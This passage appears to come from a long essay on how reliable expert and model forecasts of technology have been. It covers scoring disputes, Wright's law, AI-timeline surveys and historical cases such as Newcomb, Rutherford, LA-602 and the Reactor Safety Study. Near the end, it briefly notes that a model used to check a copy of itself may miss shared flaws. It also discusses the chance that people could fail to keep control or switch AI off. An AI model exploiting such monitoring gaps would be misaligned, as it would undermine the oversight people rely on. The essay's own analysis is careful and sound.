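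The gap between 76% and 14% reflects differences in scoring more than differences in the forecasters' skill. Suppose that in 1996 someone predicted a robotic scout vehicle for 2020. If the vehicle passed its tests in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, because they asked only whether the vehicle existed by 2020. Under the 30% rule, it would be a failure, because the vehicle came more than seven years early. If the vehicle passed in 2026, the forecast would fail Kott and Perconti's test but succeed under the 30% rule.

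Kott and Perconti's procedure was generous in other ways too. They removed caveats from the original forecasts and left out statements too vague to assess. Their list also contains contradictory forecasts. One was that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another, from a different source, was that an aerial gunship would carry one, so one of them was bound to be right. The list has a similar contradiction about laser weapons. They also did not count important technologies that arrived but that none of the five sources mentioned, which they acknowledge as a serious limitation.

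Another set of forecasts over a similar time range had a clearer standard of comparison. In 1981 researchers produced 18 scenarios for mental health care, nine that they expected to happen within 30 years and nine that they did not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is probably evidence of some skill, though not much.

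### Experts against trend lines

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) came closest to testing technology experts as Tetlock had tested political ones. It compared the probability ranges that energy specialists had given for future costs in structured surveys with the forecasts that simple models would have produced from earlier data. Both sets of forecasts were for costs in 2019, at most ten years ahead. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that splits water to make hydrogen (*How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service).

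The four models were based on two old regularities. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to experience:

cost = *a* × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is the total quantity ever produced, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so if *b* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. Moore's law, in its general form, is based on time instead of production, with costs falling by a constant percentage each year. The two laws give the same forecast if production grows exponentially at a steady rate, but differ if that rate changes.

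Models that used only past costs and production forecast technology costs better than experts did, even though the experts could use unpublished information and anticipate changes in their industries. A forecaster's 5th-to-95th-percentile range should contain the true value nine times out of ten. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', which suggests that overconfidence was part of the problem.

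Yet the models, like the experts, mostly overestimated costs. For five of the six technologies, real costs in 2019 were below the median forecasts. Meng and colleagues suspect that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which a formula fitted to earlier data could not predict. They also caution against generalising from six related technologies over one short period.

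Other studies also favor models over experts. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies by fitting each law to the early part of a cost record and checking its forecasts against the rest. Wright's law did best. In wind energy, costs soon fell faster than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) repeated the survey, and because costs had dropped so quickly, the new forecasts of future costs were 50% lower than the old ones.

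Models are not necessarily better forecasters than people, however. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, most large models of the energy economy have underestimated how quickly renewables would spread and overestimated their costs. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, found that equally defensible versions of a simple trend model can produce very different forecasts, even with the same learning rate. For example, a modeller has to decide whether factories in one region benefit from production experience in another.

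Trend models also need a trend to extend, which a technology that barely exists doesn't have. In a newer method, researchers ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit has to be customised, rather than what it will cost. They then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies of that type. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that in a check of this method on solar thermal power, onshore wind and solar panels, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with real costs. This is some evidence that experts can improve a forecast by describing technology they understand, even when they are bad at making forecasts on their own.

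### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala drew their 95 dates for human-level AI from a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950. To compare the dates, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range. If someone had given a date only for a slightly weaker or much stronger system, he used that date unchanged.

In 2012 nobody could score these predictions as Albright had scored Kahn and Wiener's, because human-level AI had not arrived. Fifteen had already failed, but none could yet have come true. Armstrong and Sotala instead looked for signs of bias. A popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and they rejected the theory because only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected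 death.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. About a third of the predictions they labelled "expert" (21 of 62) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled "non-expert". The 15 failed predictions had a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions might have the same faults, but 15 cases are too few to show much.

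The comparison of experts with non-experts relied on the misread column that Grace discovered. In Armstrong's corrected analysis, the groups also differed clearly in how often they predicted distant dates. Only 8% of predictions by AGI researchers were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% for other AI researchers and 50% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

The early dates AGI researchers give do not show that they know more. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so they may have held that view before they became experts. People who make public predictions are also self-selected, and AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* notes that they expect AI earlier than people who answer surveys. For example, the few well-known predictions from before 1980 were mostly too early, but in a rarely quoted survey by Donald Michie in the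 early 1970s, most computer researchers correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

The twenty-year pattern held up better after the correction. In Armstrong's new analysis, every group except the outsiders still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same data, found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. If forecasters had kept expecting AI by the same date, the later predictions should have put it fewer years away. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats the similarity as weak evidence that new information has little effect on the predictions.

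Repeatedly predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because a constant wait can be reasonable. A radioactive atom with a half-life of 20 years always has an even chance of decaying within the next 20 years, however long it has already lasted. If human-level AI depended on an insight that was equally likely to come in any year, a sensible forecaster would have kept saying "twenty years" for decades. But a forecaster who expected AI to come from steadily growing computing power should have predicted a shorter wait as time passed.

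### How strict should the marking be?

Both critics and defenders of futurists' track record usually rely on a few famous examples. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, looked for better evidence. His argument that AI could make this the most important century in history depends on long-range forecasting, and the economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at it, not just those famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky had researchers score the nonfiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The writers' record was neither great nor terrible, and he concluded that futurism might work well enough.

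The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), looked at a different set of futurists and found a dismal record. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% of his predictions right. Luu could not score John Naisbitt, who spotted trends by analysing newspapers, because his predictions were too vague, or Buckminster Fuller, because he made too few that could be checked. Luu thinks that Karnofsky's scorers were too lenient, and that the poor record of past futurists counts against people who try to forecast humanity's long-term problems today.

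Much of this disagreement would remain even if both men agreed on every fact. They scored different people, and Clarke's forecasts could have been decent while Kaku's were very poor. They also had to decide how to score predictions that were partly right or ambiguous. Albright's judges had the same difficulty. They largely agreed about satellite broadcasts to homes, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could describe almost anything from aerobics to steroids. Whether such a forecast counts as correct depends on how much vagueness the judge will accept.

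Even if scorers agreed on every mark, it would still be unclear what counts as a good score. Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark for "fine". A writer who makes 20 bold predictions and gets 4 right scores 20%. If the writer adds 30 safe predictions, such as that people will still drive cars in ten years, and all of them come true, the score rises to 68% with no gain in foresight. To distinguish foresight from safe guesses, a scorer needs to know how likely each event seemed at the time, which almost nobody recorded.

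The forecasts people remember are also a biased sample. In 2014, journalists praised Asimov's 1964 forecast of that year as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti know of no attempt to measure its accuracy. People remember it because Asimov was famous and some of it came true. Collections of silly predictions have the opposite bias because they leave out sensible experts who were roughly right.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. They were often too imprecise to judge, and the information needed to check the precise ones could be hard to find. Few gave probabilities or had a baseline for comparison, and it was usually unclear whether the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. He considered scoring more old forecasts himself but decided the results would not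 justify the work. Open Philanthropy, his employer, then commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts from the team behind the Mullins study. The follow-up's results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

Muehlhauser's conclusion is the best supported of the three, and it is a problem for both Karnofsky and Luu, because the record is too poor to show whether long-range forecasting works. Luu still has a practical point. Anyone who asks others to act on a forecast 30 years ahead should be able to give some reason to trust it, and the record of past futurists provides very little.

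### What the record says about transformative AI

Taken at face value, the record gives a rough idea of how much to trust a single predicted date. Suppose an expert in 2026 predicts transformative AI in 2046. Under the 30% rule, the prediction counts as correct if transformative AI arrives between 2040 and 2052. About one in seven past technology forecasts made 11 to 20 years ahead met this standard. Those forecasts were about ordinary technologies, and the arrival of transformative AI is probably harder to predict, so one in seven may be too high.

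Past errors in technology forecasts don't show whether AI forecasts should be moved earlier or later. Kahn and Wiener expected too much progress too soon, while energy experts expected too little. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late. These studies therefore don't support adding ten years to every AI forecast on the grounds that technologists are always too optimistic.

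AI belongs to the kind of technology that people have forecast best. Forecasts about computers did unusually well in Albright's study, as did forecasts about computers and robots in Fye and colleagues' study. Albright's explanation also applies to AI, since the cost of computing power has long been falling. But most of Kahn and Wiener's correct predictions about computers were that a known machine would become cheaper and more common. Someone who correctly predicts how much computing power AI developers will have in 2040 still has to judge whether it will be enough for transformative AI.

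These studies almost entirely leave out the consequences of new technology, partly by design. Kott and Perconti recommend scoring whether a technology is ready and leaving out its adoption and impact, because those depend on markets and politics. That makes forecasts easier to score, but transformative AI is defined by its impact. The closest large record of forecasts about how societies change is Tetlock's, in which experts looking a few years ahead had trouble doing better than random guessing among three outcomes.

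Researchers who score past forecasts have checked many inventions that forecasters expected, but they have not systematically counted the ones that forecasters dismissed or never thought of. This also makes it harder to judge how far to trust experts who think transformative AI is very unlikely this century. The closest figure is again Tetlock's, from politics, where about 15% of the events that experts ruled out happened anyway.

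## Experts before other first-time events

Powered flight is one of the best-known examples of something that happened after experts had ruled it out. Statistical studies suggest how often experts make such mistakes, but individual cases are better for finding out why. In each of the five cases below, experts judged something nobody had yet seen, and popular accounts get part of the story wrong.

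### Powered flight

In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb, among the most famous American scientists of his time, wrote in *Is the Airship Coming?* that the answer depended first of all on new scientific discoveries. He also predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would "carry nothing heavier than an insect" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth*, 2009).

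According to *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of an article he wrote in 1903, part of his reasoning was that if a machine is enlarged without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length but its wing area grows only with the square. Doubling every dimension makes the machine eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. The arithmetic is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so flying about 40% faster makes up the difference. Engineers can also change the design as they enlarge it.

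Newcomb also doubted that an aeroplane could land. In a 1903 article quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he imagined one moving at several hundred feet per second and falling "a dead mass" as soon as it stopped. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* reports that their best flight that day covered just over half a mile through the air in 59 seconds, or only about 45 feet per second. A pilot lands by losing the last of that speed just above the ground, and the brothers had already practised this in gliders.

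Newcomb argued that people couldn't fly long distances by existing means, though in the popular version he said they would never fly. Today in Science History records that in the same article he allowed that the twentieth century would quite likely see flight between continents. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, published after aeroplanes had succeeded, quoted his view that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. He was still wrong, because the Wrights used wood, cloth and a petrol engine, and needed no new force of nature.

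Wilbur Wright was much better placed to judge, since few people alive had as much practice with gliders. When he lectured on his gliders in September 1901, the engineer Octave Chanute introduced him by saying that engineers had avoided the subject until recently (the introduction is printed with the lecture in Wright (1901), *Some Aeronautical Experiments*). Yet in a 1908 speech quoted in Great Aviation Quotes, Wilbur confessed that in 1901, two years before the brothers flew, he had told Orville that men would not fly for 50 years.

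Wilbur made this remark to his brother after a disappointing season and recalled it seven years later, so it was hardly a considered forecast. It still shows how quickly a good judgment can go out of date. His pessimism was reasonable on the evidence he had, but that autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured how much lift different wings produced, and those measurements overturned it.

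### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a press cable in the Ashburton Guardian, reported him as saying experiments had proved that hopes of releasing the atom's energy were "moonshine".

Backreaction (2011), a physicist's blog, argues that this remark, often quoted as a great scientist's blunder, was reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing reactions that physicists set off by firing protons at atoms with a new accelerator. Protons and nuclei both carry positive charge and repel each other, so very few protons cause a reaction. The accelerator uses far more energy than those few reactions release. Rutherford was right about this, and it is still true. Backreaction also cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford was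 more aware of the possibilities than the remark suggests.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed. According to MiGFlug's *Moonshine*, whose account goes back to Szilard's own recollections, he realized how Rutherford could be wrong while crossing a London street. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever one struck it, those two could release four, then eight, and no accelerator would be needed. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

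Szilard did not know whether any element behaved like this. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

The two men's claims were compatible. Rutherford knew more than anyone about the reactions physicists had already produced, but his expertise helped much less in judging whether people could ever get energy from nuclei, because that depended on all possible reactions, including those nobody had seen. Szilard had identified what would have to be true for people to get that energy, but in 1933 an outsider had no good way of telling whether it was true.

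### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If this released enough heat to fuse more nuclei, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the physicist Hans Bethe thought this very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so there was no experimental data to rule it out.

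Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere in Los Alamos report LA-602. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, dates the report to August 1946, more than a year after the first atomic test, Trinity. Popular accounts such as Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) place it before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but Wellerstein has not seen it and is unsure whether the physicists used exactly the same argument before Trinity.

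The argument in LA-602 compares two rates. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss comes from hot electrons, which emit X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The report defines

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

and the reaction dies out if this is above 1.

To calculate the gain, Konopinski and his colleagues needed the fusion rate, which nobody had measured. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming, in effect, that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but reaching the most worrying temperatures would have taken far bigger bombs than anyone was then considering.

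LA-602 does not contain the three-in-a-million odds of disaster that some popular accounts attribute to the physicists. It concludes that the reaction could not reasonably be expected to spread, but it also mentions the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and calls for more work. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979, two physicists at Livermore calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

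The experts were right about something no one had experienced, and they had good reasons. They used tested physics for the energy losses and a worst-case assumption in place of the missing measurement. The later experiments are much better evidence that they were right than the atmosphere's survival, because no one would have been alive to observe the other outcome.

### Castle Bravo

Nuclear physicists made a worse prediction about a bomb they had designed themselves. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

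The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the rest was lithium-7. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that releases a lot of energy when it fuses. The designers expected little from the lithium-7, but a fast neutron can break it into helium, tritium and another neutron, so it added a great deal of energy.

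Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, dispute the usual story that the yield astonished everyone and caused the radioactive fallout that harmed people on nearby islands. Eleven days before the test, the designers sent the task force a message giving an upper limit of about 15 megatons, which they did not expect but wanted safety planners to allow for. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told planners to keep aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have saved the crews' lives. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the people involved. But they cite the message itself, which is better evidence than the 8-megaton maximum given in the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

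The fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached them even if the yield had been what the designers expected, since a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of similar height and width. If so, a correct forecast of the yield would not have protected them.

The best guess was too low by a factor of 2.5 because the model left out a reaction, but the upper limit was still high enough. Ogle made aircrews safer by planning for the upper limit instead of the best guess, which he could do without knowing what the designers had missed.

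### The Reactor Safety Study

By the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know the chance of a major accident at a nuclear power station. None had happened, and earlier estimates differed wildly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two from the 1960s. One put the chance as high as one in 500 per year of reactor operation. Even the most pessimistic figure in the other implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one major accident. The manufacturer General Electric later put the odds of one type of failure at less than one in 400 trillion, while independent experts put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

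The commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to do better. About 60 people worked for three years on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). They broke each accident down into smaller failures whose rates were known. An "event tree" starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A "fault tree" starts with the failure of a safety system and traces it back to pumps, valves and operators. Multiplying the probabilities along a path of branches gives a probability for an accident that has never occurred.

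The method can badly underestimate risk if failures share a cause. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a fire disables both, the chance that both fail is about eleven times as high.

The study put the chance of a core melting at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the risk of 1,000 deaths from a hundred reactors with the same risk from a meteor strike, and gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way.

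After fierce criticism, the regulator appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but found that the study had too little data and handled failures with a common cause poorly. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

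Ten weeks later, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Wellock argues that the accident restored the study's credibility. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was neglecting all three. At Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance led to a small leak through a stuck valve, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

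The accident is weaker evidence about the headline probability. American reactors of this kind had run for some 200 reactor-years by 1975 and perhaps 400 by the time of the accident. At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%, or about 10% at the pessimistic end of the stated range. A single accident is therefore modest evidence that the estimate was too low. It is stronger evidence against Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply to Lewis that judged the study's average most likely 12 times too pessimistic. If that correction applied to core melts, the chance of one by 1979 was about one in 600. Even this reply agreed that the error bars were much too small.

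So the study was more useful for identifying where the danger lay than for estimating how large it was. The regulator made a similar distinction in 1979, when it told its staff that they could use the estimates, with care, to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision.

### When the calculation may be wrong

The largest accident in Rasmussen's study would have killed 3,300 people, and he put its probability at about one in a billion per reactor per year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a figure like that at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The probability that matters also has to include the chance that it isn't:

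P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in 10,000. Then

P(X) ≈ (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/10,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000

The risk is about a hundred times higher than the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the original calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total.

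Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they examined all of them as closely as the leading journals do, so one in 1,000 is not a pessimistic figure for serious flaws. Flaws can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. They use the Castle Bravo nuclear test as an example of a flawed model, and as an example of flawed theory they use the physicist Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within. Some experts still give probabilities far lower than any argument could support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing the safety of particle colliders spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

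The weak point is the risk if the argument is flawed, which was one in 10,000 in the example but is usually unknown. If it were one in 100 million, the total would stay close to the report's one in a billion. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues describe a flaw in the safety case for a collider in New York that physicists overlooked for the collider's first five years of operation. The case relied on the Earth's survival so far, without allowing for the fact that only people on surviving planets can make such an argument. When two researchers corrected this flaw, their new upper limit on the risk was lower than the old one.

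Ord and colleagues answer another objection, that the reasoning would forbid everything because no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also suggest reducing the extra risk by finding several independent arguments for safety, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail.

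This reasoning matters most for extreme probabilities. Suppose someone argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is only one in a million because people will always be able to switch the machines off. If there is a 10% chance that this argument fails, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, the total risk is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the original figure. Likewise, a possible flaw in the argument should make someone who is 99.9% sure of catastrophe less confident. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw would hardly change an estimate of 10%. But arguments about AI are much more likely to be flawed than those in published physics, so even moderate estimates could be far off in either direction.

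### What memorable cases can show

In most of these cases, the experts left something out. Newcomb's arithmetic about size, Rutherford's view of proton beams and Rasmussen's fault trees were sound as far as they went, but the experts wrongly assumed that their analysis covered everything important. Rechecking their calculations could not have shown them what was missing.

These cases can't show how often experts are wrong, because people remember them for being dramatic. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 proposed inventions and are right about 980 of them. Collections of foolish predictions will include some of the 20 mistakes and none of the 980 successes. Few people quote the patent examiners who turned down perpetual-motion machines, although they were right every time. Szilard is famous partly because uranium happened to have the property he needed. Other physicists probably had equally clever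 ideas that we don't hear about because they came to nothing.

The selection also distorts which kind of mistake seems typical. People tend to forget wrong claims that something is coming soon, such as those about the nuclear-powered aeroplane, while wrong claims that something is impossible make good anecdotes.

A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Wilbur Wright's case shows that even the leading practitioner of a technology may not foresee its success two years ahead, and LA-602 is evidence that people can judge an event without having seen similar ones.

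### How complete the theory was

LA-602 succeeded because physicists had a nearly complete theory of the process that worried them. The table compares what experts had to work with in each case.

| Question | What tested theory or data covered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1901 | Weight and engine power | Reliable figures for lift; a way to control the machine |
| Nuclear energy, 1933 | Proton beams and known reactions | Whether any element could sustain a chain reaction |
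| Ignition of the atmosphere, 1946 | Energy losses, and an upper limit on gains | The true fusion rate, which the argument did not need |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Fusion, and the behaviour of lithium-6 | The contribution of lithium-7 |
| Reactor accidents, 1975 | Failure rates of many parts | Failures with a shared cause; much of human behaviour |
| When transformative AI will arrive | Trends in computing power, cost and test scores | How much is enough, and whether AI needs new ideas |
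| What transformative AI will do | Effects of weaker AI and earlier machines | The aims of the AI, and how much control people will keep |

Predicting when transformative AI will arrive is most like the cases in the first two rows. AI researchers know a great deal about existing methods, as Rutherford did about proton beams, but the date may depend on a discovery nobody has made. A researcher who says that current methods will never be enough could be right about those methods and still wrong about the date, and optimists could make the same mistake.

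An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, resembles the ignition problem in that it depends on whether gains exceed losses. Each round of progress would have to speed up research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. In 1946 physicists could put an upper limit on the energy gain and calculate the energy loss, but nobody has a tested theory of either effect in AI research.

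For the risk of accidents, even Rasmussen had advantages that AI researchers lack. His team had failure rates for pumps and valves from years of use, and a pump doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it. Failures with a common cause, which his study handled badly, would be an even bigger problem for AI. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work, the checker may miss the other's mistakes because both have the same flaws.

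## What experts say about AI timelines, and how wording changes the answer

No tested theory gives a date for transformative AI, so most published timelines come from asking people. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, each time contacting researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues.

### The surveys and their headline dates

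In the best-known earlier poll, conducted in 2012–13, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of this. AGI specialists gave the earliest dates.

AI Impacts used a stricter definition, asking when machines would do everything better and more cheaply than people. The table shows its combined forecasts from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) covers every occupation.

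| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The December 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, everyone who had published at any of six venues and whose address it could find, and 15% took part. The response rate was about 17% in 2022 and somewhat higher in 2016, when it invited authors from only two conferences. These figures come from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the surveys.

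*2022 AI expert survey results* pointed out that the expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 37 between 2016 and 2022, because the forecast date hardly moved. A forecast should behave this way if nothing surprising happens, unlike the old habit of always putting AI twenty years away. Over the next year, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier.

Researchers changed their minds much less about the steps along the way. AI Impacts also asked when AI would manage particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year. Of the 18 tasks that could be compared with 2016, 15 had later dates. The one-year shift does not easily explain why the forecasts for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and those for FAOL 48 years earlier. Perhaps ChatGPT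 persuaded researchers that the remaining steps would follow quickly, or distant dates may simply be easier to move.

The average forecast can also stay stable while some respondents change theirs a lot. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, whose combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2060, almost the same as in 2016. But the same team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and that group's forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

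### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The two right-hand columns of the table contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a surgeon's or plumber's job. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI. It might even come first, since some tasks, such as winning obscure board games, aren't part of any occupation. Yet in the 2023 answers FAOL comes 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was even wider in 2016 and 2022.

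AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI and the 774 who answered about FAOL should have held much the same views.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The combined forecast for FAOL reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so it is probably near 15% in 2047, when the HLMI forecast reaches 50%. For the difference in wording to explain that gap, respondents would have to think disruption about 70% likely, even if it ruled out FAOL completely. That seems unlikely among people willing to take a 15-minute survey about the future of science.

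Another possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has only read a definition.

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more explanations. People may have ignored the instruction to consider feasibility and instead forecast when businesses would replace their workers. Or they may have pictured physical work when they thought about jobs but not when they thought about tasks. The occupations respondents named count against the second explanation, because the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by science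 with 77. AI researchers seem to have expected people like themselves to be among the last to lose their jobs.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the timeline indirectly, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it and projecting that rate forward. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because each answer covers a single area and the last few areas could take much longer.

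None of this shows which date better represents what researchers believe. Most of them probably had no settled date in mind and came up with one based on whatever the question made them think of. Most news reports quote only 2047, which is the answer to one of two questions. AI Impacts also reported only one answer when it first announced the 2022 results, though it admitted that leaving out FAOL was biased. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 results, advises against using either question alone.

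### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts also asks every question about dates in two ways. Half the respondents get fixed time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the chance that something will be feasible within each. The other half get fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. A person with a definite belief about the timing should give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

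In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents by what year high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a given chance of existing, and their answers put a 50% chance at 2040. It asked others how likely HLMI was by a given year, and their answers implied a 50% chance by 2057. The second wording also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

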